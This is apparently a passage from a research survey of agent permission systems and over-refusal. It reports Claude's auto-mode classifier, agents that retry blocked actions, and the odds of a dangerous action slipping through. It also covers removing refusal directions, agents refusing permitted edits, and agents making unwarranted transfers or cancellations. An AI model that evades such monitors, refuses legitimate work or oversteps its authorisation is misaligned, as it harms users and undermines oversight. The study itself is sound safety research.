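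Fixed rules don't make the verdicts fully repeatable, because the model's answers vary. Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 calls 20 times. All five answers stayed the same across the 20 runs for only 6% of the calls. The final verdict stayed the same for 42%, compared with 32% when the model gave the verdict directly. The system may therefore block a harmless action one day and permit it the next, and the user has no list entry to correct.

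In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) do more of the work before deployment. A model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, then revises them over several rounds, using records of legitimate tasks to find rules that are too strict and records of successful attacks to find rules that are too loose. After each revision, a solver searches for any case where the rules would violate safety requirements. People then review and freeze the rules. When the agent runs, the frozen rules decide whether to allow each call, and a model only fills in facts about the call, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source.

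The solver can prove that the rules forbid what the requirements forbid, but not that they permit what a task needs. A set of rules that denied everything would pass the solver's check, just as a robot that never moves satisfies a specification with no goal. Only the records of legitimate tasks lead the rules to permit more, so the method works well only if later tasks resemble those records.

On AgentDyn, with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, 76.7% of tasks succeeded with no defence and 60.0% with ActGov's rules, while successful attacks fell from 8.6% to 0.7%. When the rules were learned on AgentDojo instead, only 10.0% of the AgentDyn tasks succeeded. The 60.0% may be too high, because Zhang, Peng and colleagues split their data by pairs of a task and an attack, so some tasks used to revise the rules may also have appeared in the test.

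### A model in place of the user

Claude Code's auto mode is the most widely used of these alternatives. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November 2026 it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

Auto mode still contains a list of actions that run without review. According to Anthropic, these are uses of tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Narrow rules the user has written still apply, but auto mode ignores rules that would permit almost any program, such as one allowing all Python commands. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action.

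The classifier works in two stages. First, the model gives a quick one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, it considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
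|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but misses more than twice as many of the actions it should stop. There were only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic also tested a version that couldn't see the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked many actions that users had plainly requested.

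In Anthropic's later study with paid testers, auto mode had an 89% block rate for dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it would still have let 11% through. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of those using auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

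An outside test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave much worse results. They asked Claude Code to do tasks such as deleting old branches and cancelling jobs, and varied how clearly each request identified its target. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Their counts imply that 51 of the 142 unsafe actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode exempts some kinds of action from review, including edits inside a project. That exemption is safe only if the project contains nothing the user would mind losing.

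The requests were designed to be ambiguous, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. But they show that a false-block rate of 0.4% depends heavily on what users ask for.

### Judging a command by what it does

Some false blocks happen because the judge can't predict what a command will do. The command `make clean` deletes temporary files in one project and may delete the source code in another, depending on a file not named in the command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, present Caper, which saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there, and gives an approving model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

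Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this on 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one the tool also destroyed a file the user needed. The approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions without the report and 1.0% with it. Asking the model to predict the effects left the rate at 61.8%. Auto mode blocked only 3.9% of the harmless versions, but 62.7% of the dangerous ones ended in harm, compared with 7.8% under Caper.

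Caper can therefore judge general shell commands, which LEANGUARD, the guard built by Sankar and colleagues, had to block outright.

This works only for effects that can be undone. Restoring a snapshot can't recall a payment or an email, so Caper disconnects the workspace from the network during the trial run. The approver also blocks some useful work. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the share that agents completed safely fell from 57.4% with no approval step to 48.6% with Caper, while the share ending in harm fell from 19.7% to 6.7%.

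### Recovering from a false block

Even a low rate of false blocks adds up over a long session. If the classifier reviews 200 harmless actions and wrongly blocks each with probability 0.4%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

If every block ended the session, more than half of the sessions ended this way would be stopped by mistake. Auto mode instead tells the agent why the action was blocked and instructs it to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. Anthropic says a false block then usually requires only one retry, but gives no figure for how often the agent recovers.

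*Sapien* measures how often agents recover from a blocked action. After a block, the system shows the agent which argument failed and the rule that applies. On Toolathlon's long tasks, agents resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo's short tasks, an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 denials (31%), and 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed. Most blocks on the short tasks stopped the step that made the requested change, such as updating a payment, and no other step could replace it. An explanation helps only when the agent has another way to complete the task.

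Auto mode therefore needs a way to stop an agent that keeps failing. It escalates to the user after three consecutive blocks or twenty in a session. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 reviewed actions to accumulate twenty false blocks, compared with about 235 with the fast check alone. Three false blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance, so three consecutive blocks usually mean that the agent keeps attempting something the classifier blocks. A person can tell whether that is a dangerous action or an essential step.

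The limit also caps the harm from a mistake, whereas nothing stopped the agents in Boundary-Bench that kept requesting blocked websites. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, so the fallback evidently doesn't bring back most of the old prompts.

Retries also give a dangerous action another chance to get through. If the classifier misses 17% of such actions and judges each attempt independently, an agent that tries three times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43. Real verdicts on similar attempts are probably correlated, which would lower the figure, but the added risk is another reason to stop after three blocks.

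### Are these still allow-only specifications?

The read exemption keeps the allow-only default, since it only adds tools that a person has checked. *Sapien* mostly keeps it too. Some of its rules depend on a model's answer to a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, but a "yes" can't permit anything that the other rules forbid. The exception is a deferred part of the policy, which can add permissions that nobody had written when the task began.

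MetaPermit nominally denies by default, but it has no list limiting what it may permit. Any call can go ahead if the model describes it as clear, relevant and justified. Ma and colleagues call their guarantee "architectural rather than semantic" because the same description always gets the same verdict, but the description may be wrong. ActGov also relies on a model's description, but its rules first limit each task to certain tools and resources.

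Auto mode is closer to a forbid-list written in general terms. Its instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as irreversible deletion and sending internal data outside, and it is meant to let the rest run. The instructions also include an allow-only rule: the classifier must treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. But a model has to decide what the user's words authorise, and Anthropic found that it makes most of its mistakes in that decision.

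A user who replaces a fixed list with a judge loses the assurance that an effect nobody considered will not happen. Suppose an agent attempts five dangerous actions over a year, and the judge has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.61. A list that omits all five blocks them all, provided that the software enforces it and no listed action can produce the same effect.

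Real lists often fail that last condition. A rule that permits every Python program guarantees almost nothing, so a user loses very little by replacing it with auto mode. The loss is much greater for someone who has a short, checked list for a narrow job.

A fixed list also depends on a model's judgement when a model writes it. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how many unneeded calls a defence would allow and how many needed ones it would refuse, whether or not an agent attempts them. In one task, an agent has to change a rent payment to 1,200, and the paper tests each defence with that amount and three wrong ones. AC4A, which enforces a fixed policy written by a model, allowed all four when Claude Sonnet 5 had written the policy and refused all four when Claude Haiku 4.5 had. Auto mode allowed the correct amount and refused the two wrong ones that reached it. One task isn't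 enough to rank the systems, but a fixed policy is clearly no more reliable than whoever wrote it.

A model that can only remove permissions from a list preserves the list's guarantee but can't supply a missing permission. Letting the model add permissions can rescue a blocked task, but the guarantee then depends on its judgement. An author can instead apply a fixed rule to the few effects that must never happen and leave the rest to a model. Anthropic's "hard denies" partly do this, since neither the user's request nor the agent's reasons can override them in auto mode, but the classifier still has to recognise the forbidden action. A lock outside the model's control would give a firmer guarantee. With such a lock on the outside door, the switch robot could use its judgement about the boxes. If it misjudged one, the user might lose what was inside, but the outside door would stay shut.

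## Is over-refusal in trained assistants the same failure?

Over-refusal and a missing permission look much the same to a user, because either way an acceptable task doesn't get done. But a permission is missing because someone forgot to list it, while an over-refusing model has learned to treat an acceptable request as harmful, which can't be fixed by adding a line to a file. Over-refusal also lacks the main benefit of an allow-only list, which is preventing harm, because a model that refuses too much may still help with something harmful.

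*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to translate "How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?" into French. The translation doesn't explain how to make the gas, so the model has no reason to refuse. It may refuse anyway, as if the user had asked for instructions.

### How do researchers measure over-refusal?

Researchers write prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, and count how many a model refuses. XSTest, an early benchmark from 2024, pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives an example of such a pair: a model should tell a user how to blow up a balloon but not how to blow up a house. The later OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 machine-generated prompts.

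A low refusal rate doesn't by itself show good judgement. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares 19 models on biology research prompts, after testing them on 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Eight models refused these at least 95% of the time, but seven did so only 9% to 73% of the time. A model in the second group that answers nearly every legitimate biology question may do so just because it seldom refuses anything.

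Published rates also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on requests related to its usage policy, and its figures for late-2025 models were well under 1%. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models decide whether an agent's action should proceed or wait. They held back 28.1% of the actions that should have proceeded and allowed only 1.0% of those that should have waited. But 51 of the benchmark's 106 cases were designed to provoke over-refusal, so the 28.1% rate isn't an estimate of how often users would encounter it.

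Some refusals come from a content filter around the model rather than from the model itself. In *RefusalBench*'s test of prompts that models should refuse, this was true of every refusal from the four Anthropic models. When one of Fable 5's filters flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one outside evaluation, mostly science questions. Another evaluator, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Users can't easily tell whether the model or the filter is at fault, but the difference matters for fixing the problem because a developer can adjust the filter without changing the model.

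### How does a model learn to refuse the wrong things?

One cause of over-refusal is the wording of the refusals that developers use in training. Kim and Kim noticed that these usually consist of a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a reason. They fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the replies to the harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B answered two sets of test prompts after this fine-tuning.

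| Training replies to harmful requests | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 44% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% | 5% |

Starting replies with "Thank you for asking!" in training did almost as much damage as starting them with a refusal. Kim and Kim conclude that with a fixed opening, the model learns to connect alarming words with the opening and pays less attention to what the user wants. They also examined which words in 79 harmless prompts most affected the start of the model's reply. After training with stock refusals, these were isolated risky words in 48 of the prompts. After training with reasons alone, they were meaningful parts of the request in 78.

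Maskey and colleagues looked inside a finished model, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and decoding simple ciphers, and varied how sensitive the text was. At each layer, the network represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, or vector. By averaging these vectors over groups of prompts, they calculated two directions:

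*r* = average(harmful, refused) − average(harmless, answered)

*v* = average(harmless, refused) − average(harmless, answered)

The first direction, *r*, captures correct refusals and the second, *v*, over-refusals. An established way to suppress refusal is to remove *r* from every vector *h* as the model runs:

*h* ← *h* − (*h* · *r̂*) *r̂*

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. This cut the refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, so a single direction accounts for much of that behaviour.

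It doesn't account for over-refusal nearly as well. The cosine similarity between *r* and *v* was only 0.41 at layer 17, so removing *r* takes away about 0.41² ≈ 17% of the squared length of *v*. The over-refusal direction also varied from task to task. A translation that the model wrongly refused was represented close to other translations and far from harmful requests. The model apparently recognised the task correctly but refused anyway because of the text. Removing *r* therefore suppressed correct refusals more than mistaken ones.

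These measurements come from one fairly small model. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, and Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that differences in wording may explain why a classifier could separate the two types of refusal so easily.

### What does it look like in an agent?

An over-refusing agent may fail to start a task it has full permission to do. Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *1GC-7RC*, asked coding agents to improve machine-learning programs on a single graphics card. They locked the file that prepares and scores the data, but let the agents edit the training program and write new versions of it. In early trials in spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes treated these files as untrusted third-party code and refused to change them. It gave reasons such as "I should not modify code I did not write", and the refused runs typically ended with no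 edits and no trained model.

Kampa and colleagues then told every agent that the files in the workspace were its own and that it should ignore internal system reminders suggesting otherwise. Opus 4.7 still refused in one of its 35 scored runs. The mention of reminders suggests that written warnings in the agent's software contributed to the problem, so it may not have been purely a learned habit. Opus 4.7 also achieved the best average improvement of the seven agents tested, so it wasn't generally timid or incapable.

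An agent's willingness to work can also change during a conversation. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) started conversations with harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, and then gave the agent ordinary tasks. The table shows the share of the ordinary tasks each model refused.

| Model | No earlier refusals | 3 earlier refusals | 20 earlier refusals |
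|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 8.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 2.8% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7% | 19.1% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

For Llama-3.3-70B, more than half the increase came from the first three refusals. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because this 70-billion-parameter model reacted much more strongly than the smallest Qwen model. Sun and colleagues scripted the refusals, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's own refusals would have the same effect. Twenty harmful requests in a row would also be unusual for most users.

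The extra refusals didn't always make the agents safer, either. On AgentHarm, a separate set of harmful tasks, the share that Qwen3-30B-A3B handled safely fell from 63% to 22% after the scripted refusals. The model had hardly changed how it treated legitimate tasks.

### How do the two failures compare?

| | Missing permission | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The author omitted a harmless effect | The model misclassifies an acceptable request |
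| Form of the restriction | A rule that people can read | A tendency spread through the model's weights |
| Who can change it | Whoever controls the list | Mainly the developer, though users can rephrase or explain |
| Stability | Stays the same until somebody edits the list | Varies with wording, earlier conversation and model version |
| How to find it | Compare the list with what the task needs, or read the denials | Try many acceptable requests and judge the replies |

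In practice, the biggest difference appears when somebody corrects a mistake. Adding the second door to the switch robot's list leaves the carpet's status unchanged, but training a model on one subject may affect its behaviour on another. Kim and Kim showed this with five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each of five training sets, they added stock refusals only to replies to harmful requests containing one of the words. Adding refusals for "shoot" reduced the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered from 88% to 72%. It also reduced the share for "money", which it didn't target, from 60% to 42%, a loss of nine answers out of 50 questions. Adding refusals for any of the other three words reduced the "money" share too.

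Detection differs less than it might appear from the table. A log of denials can miss gaps in a list, as it did in the *Sapien* experiments, while refusals at least appear in the conversation. But somebody has to decide whether the refused request was acceptable, and people may disagree about a borderline chemistry question, though they wouldn't disagree about whether a list contains a certain tool.

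The two failures also differ in the protection they offer. An incomplete list can still block harms its author never considered, but a model that refuses harmless requests can still comply with harmful ones. Kim and Kim's Llama model, trained with stock refusals and reasons, failed to answer 61% of the harmless XSTest prompts properly, yet it complied with 25% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, one of the benchmarks they used to test resistance to manipulation. Reducing over-refusal therefore needn't reduce protection, whereas adding a permission to a strict list always allows something the list used to block.

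The analogy is closer for incentives. A developer may face a public scandal if its model helps someone commit a crime, but refusing a harmless question wastes only a few minutes of one user's time. The developer therefore has reason to accept many needless refusals to avoid one harmful answer, much as a list's author may prefer a stalled robot to a broken vase. Anthropic, for example, says in its account of Fable 5.1 that it kept a wide safety margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses.

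Refusal training can also make an assistant safe in the trivial way that a robot that never moves is safe. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 18,749 examples that mixed refusals of harmful requests with ordinary uses of tools. The model then handled 91.4% of harmful requests safely, up from 44.1%. But its accuracy on a benchmark of multi-step tool use, which a test of safety alone would have missed, fell from 64% to 17% because it largely stopped calling tools.

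Users respond to both problems by looking for looser settings. Kampa and colleagues' instruction to ignore certain reminders was a sensible fix in a sealed workspace, but an agent following it would also ignore a correct warning about someone else's code. Broad allow-rules carry a similar risk. People who run a model on their own computers can go further and remove its refusal direction, but this also suppresses correct refusals.

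### What are developers doing about it?

Developers now treat needless refusal as a failure. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic describes over-caution as a real risk and says that failing to help usually has a downside, even when it is the right choice. OpenAI's safe-completions method, introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, trains the model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. Training focuses more on whether the answer is safe than on whether the request is. This resembles Weld and Etzioni's move from restricting actions to restricting effects, since a request that sounds dangerous often has a harmless answer.

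Reducing harmful compliance and over-refusal at the same time remains difficult. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 reliably gave harmless responses to harmful requests while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, however, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

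A developer can act more quickly with an outside classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Users asking everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results, benefited most. A false alarm also does less harm when it switches models than when it causes a refusal, because the user still gets an answer. A system with an allow-only list could similarly send a blocked action to a slower, more restricted tool.

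Researchers have tested several repairs to the model itself. Kim and Kim's takes little work, since developers only have to rewrite the refusals in their training data. Omitting the stock phrase had little effect on the models' general abilities or their resistance to manipulation, but it raised compliance with some plainly harmful requests from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. The largest models they tested had fewer than 80 billion parameters, so the repair may work differently on the much larger ones that most people use.

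Maskey and colleagues tried a separate correction for each task instead of removing the same direction for every task. This eliminated over-refusal in their tests and disrupted correct refusals less. But someone has to identify each task and prepare a correction for it, so the method could miss unfamiliar tasks, just as allow-only lists omit things they should allow.

Another approach begins before a model learns to be an assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) added short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents in a model's initial training data. The comments related each document to a written set of values. In experiments on small models, this improved resistance to manipulation without a matching rise in needless refusals. Versions of the model refused 13.6% to 17.2% of harmless prompts. SafeLM, whose developers had added refusals and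 safer rewrites of harmful text to its initial training data, refused 33.2%. When Minder and colleagues gave SafeLM their own final stage of training, its rate fell to 17.3%, but attacks on it also succeeded more often.

Sun and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs no training: have the agent complete ordinary tasks first. Completing twenty such tasks raised the share of later harmful requests that agents handled safely by 9 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model. Their skill with tools stayed about the same on average. Five to ten tasks usually gave most of the benefit. The study tested only open models, and some of these still acted on around 40% of the harmful requests even after completing the ordinary tasks.

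### What about agents that should have refused?

A developer who only tries to reduce refusals may end up with an agent that acts when it should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models for both unnecessary refusals and failures to stop, using 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records, so the agent should refuse or ask a question instead. The agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right.

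Under this scoring, an agent that always acts fails every pair, and so does one that always refuses. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. In *SteerBench-Work*, by contrast, a system that lets every action proceed scores 52.8%.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, models got 80.6% of tasks right when they should act but only 59.1% when they should not. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better when it should not act (79.0%) than when it should (76.5%). That fits its reluctance to edit its own workspace, although an agent can fail a task it should do for reasons other than refusal.

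Liu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of *SteerBench-Work*, where models almost never allow a bad action. But the two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their cases. In *SteerBench-Work*, models make a decision about an action, while in *AgentAbstain* the agent carries out the task itself. The models in Pochampally's *DelegationBench* showed a similar gap between judging an action and doing the work. Tests that only require a judgement may therefore make agents look more cautious than they are.

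When the problem came to light only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had already returned the evidence the agent needed to stop. Agents were no more careful when a task involved changes such as sending or deleting. They correctly held back on 58.5% of those tasks, and on 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. In one case, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account lacked the money.

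Agents did best when the tools they needed were missing, passing 67% of those pairs, and worst when the evidence conflicted, passing 28%. This is somewhat encouraging for allow-only lists, because a missing permission is more like a missing tool than a contradiction between documents. But the agents Cheng and colleagues tested often carried on without essential tools, so the 67% result doesn't mean agents will reliably stop.

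A list of permitted actions would prevent only some of these errors. It would stop an agent without permission to move money from making a transfer. It wouldn't help a traveller who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book another, because the agent needs permission to cancel. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. A rule about the order of actions, like those in *Sapien*, could require the agent to find a suitable new flight before cancelling the old one, but only if whoever wrote the rules had anticipated the problem.
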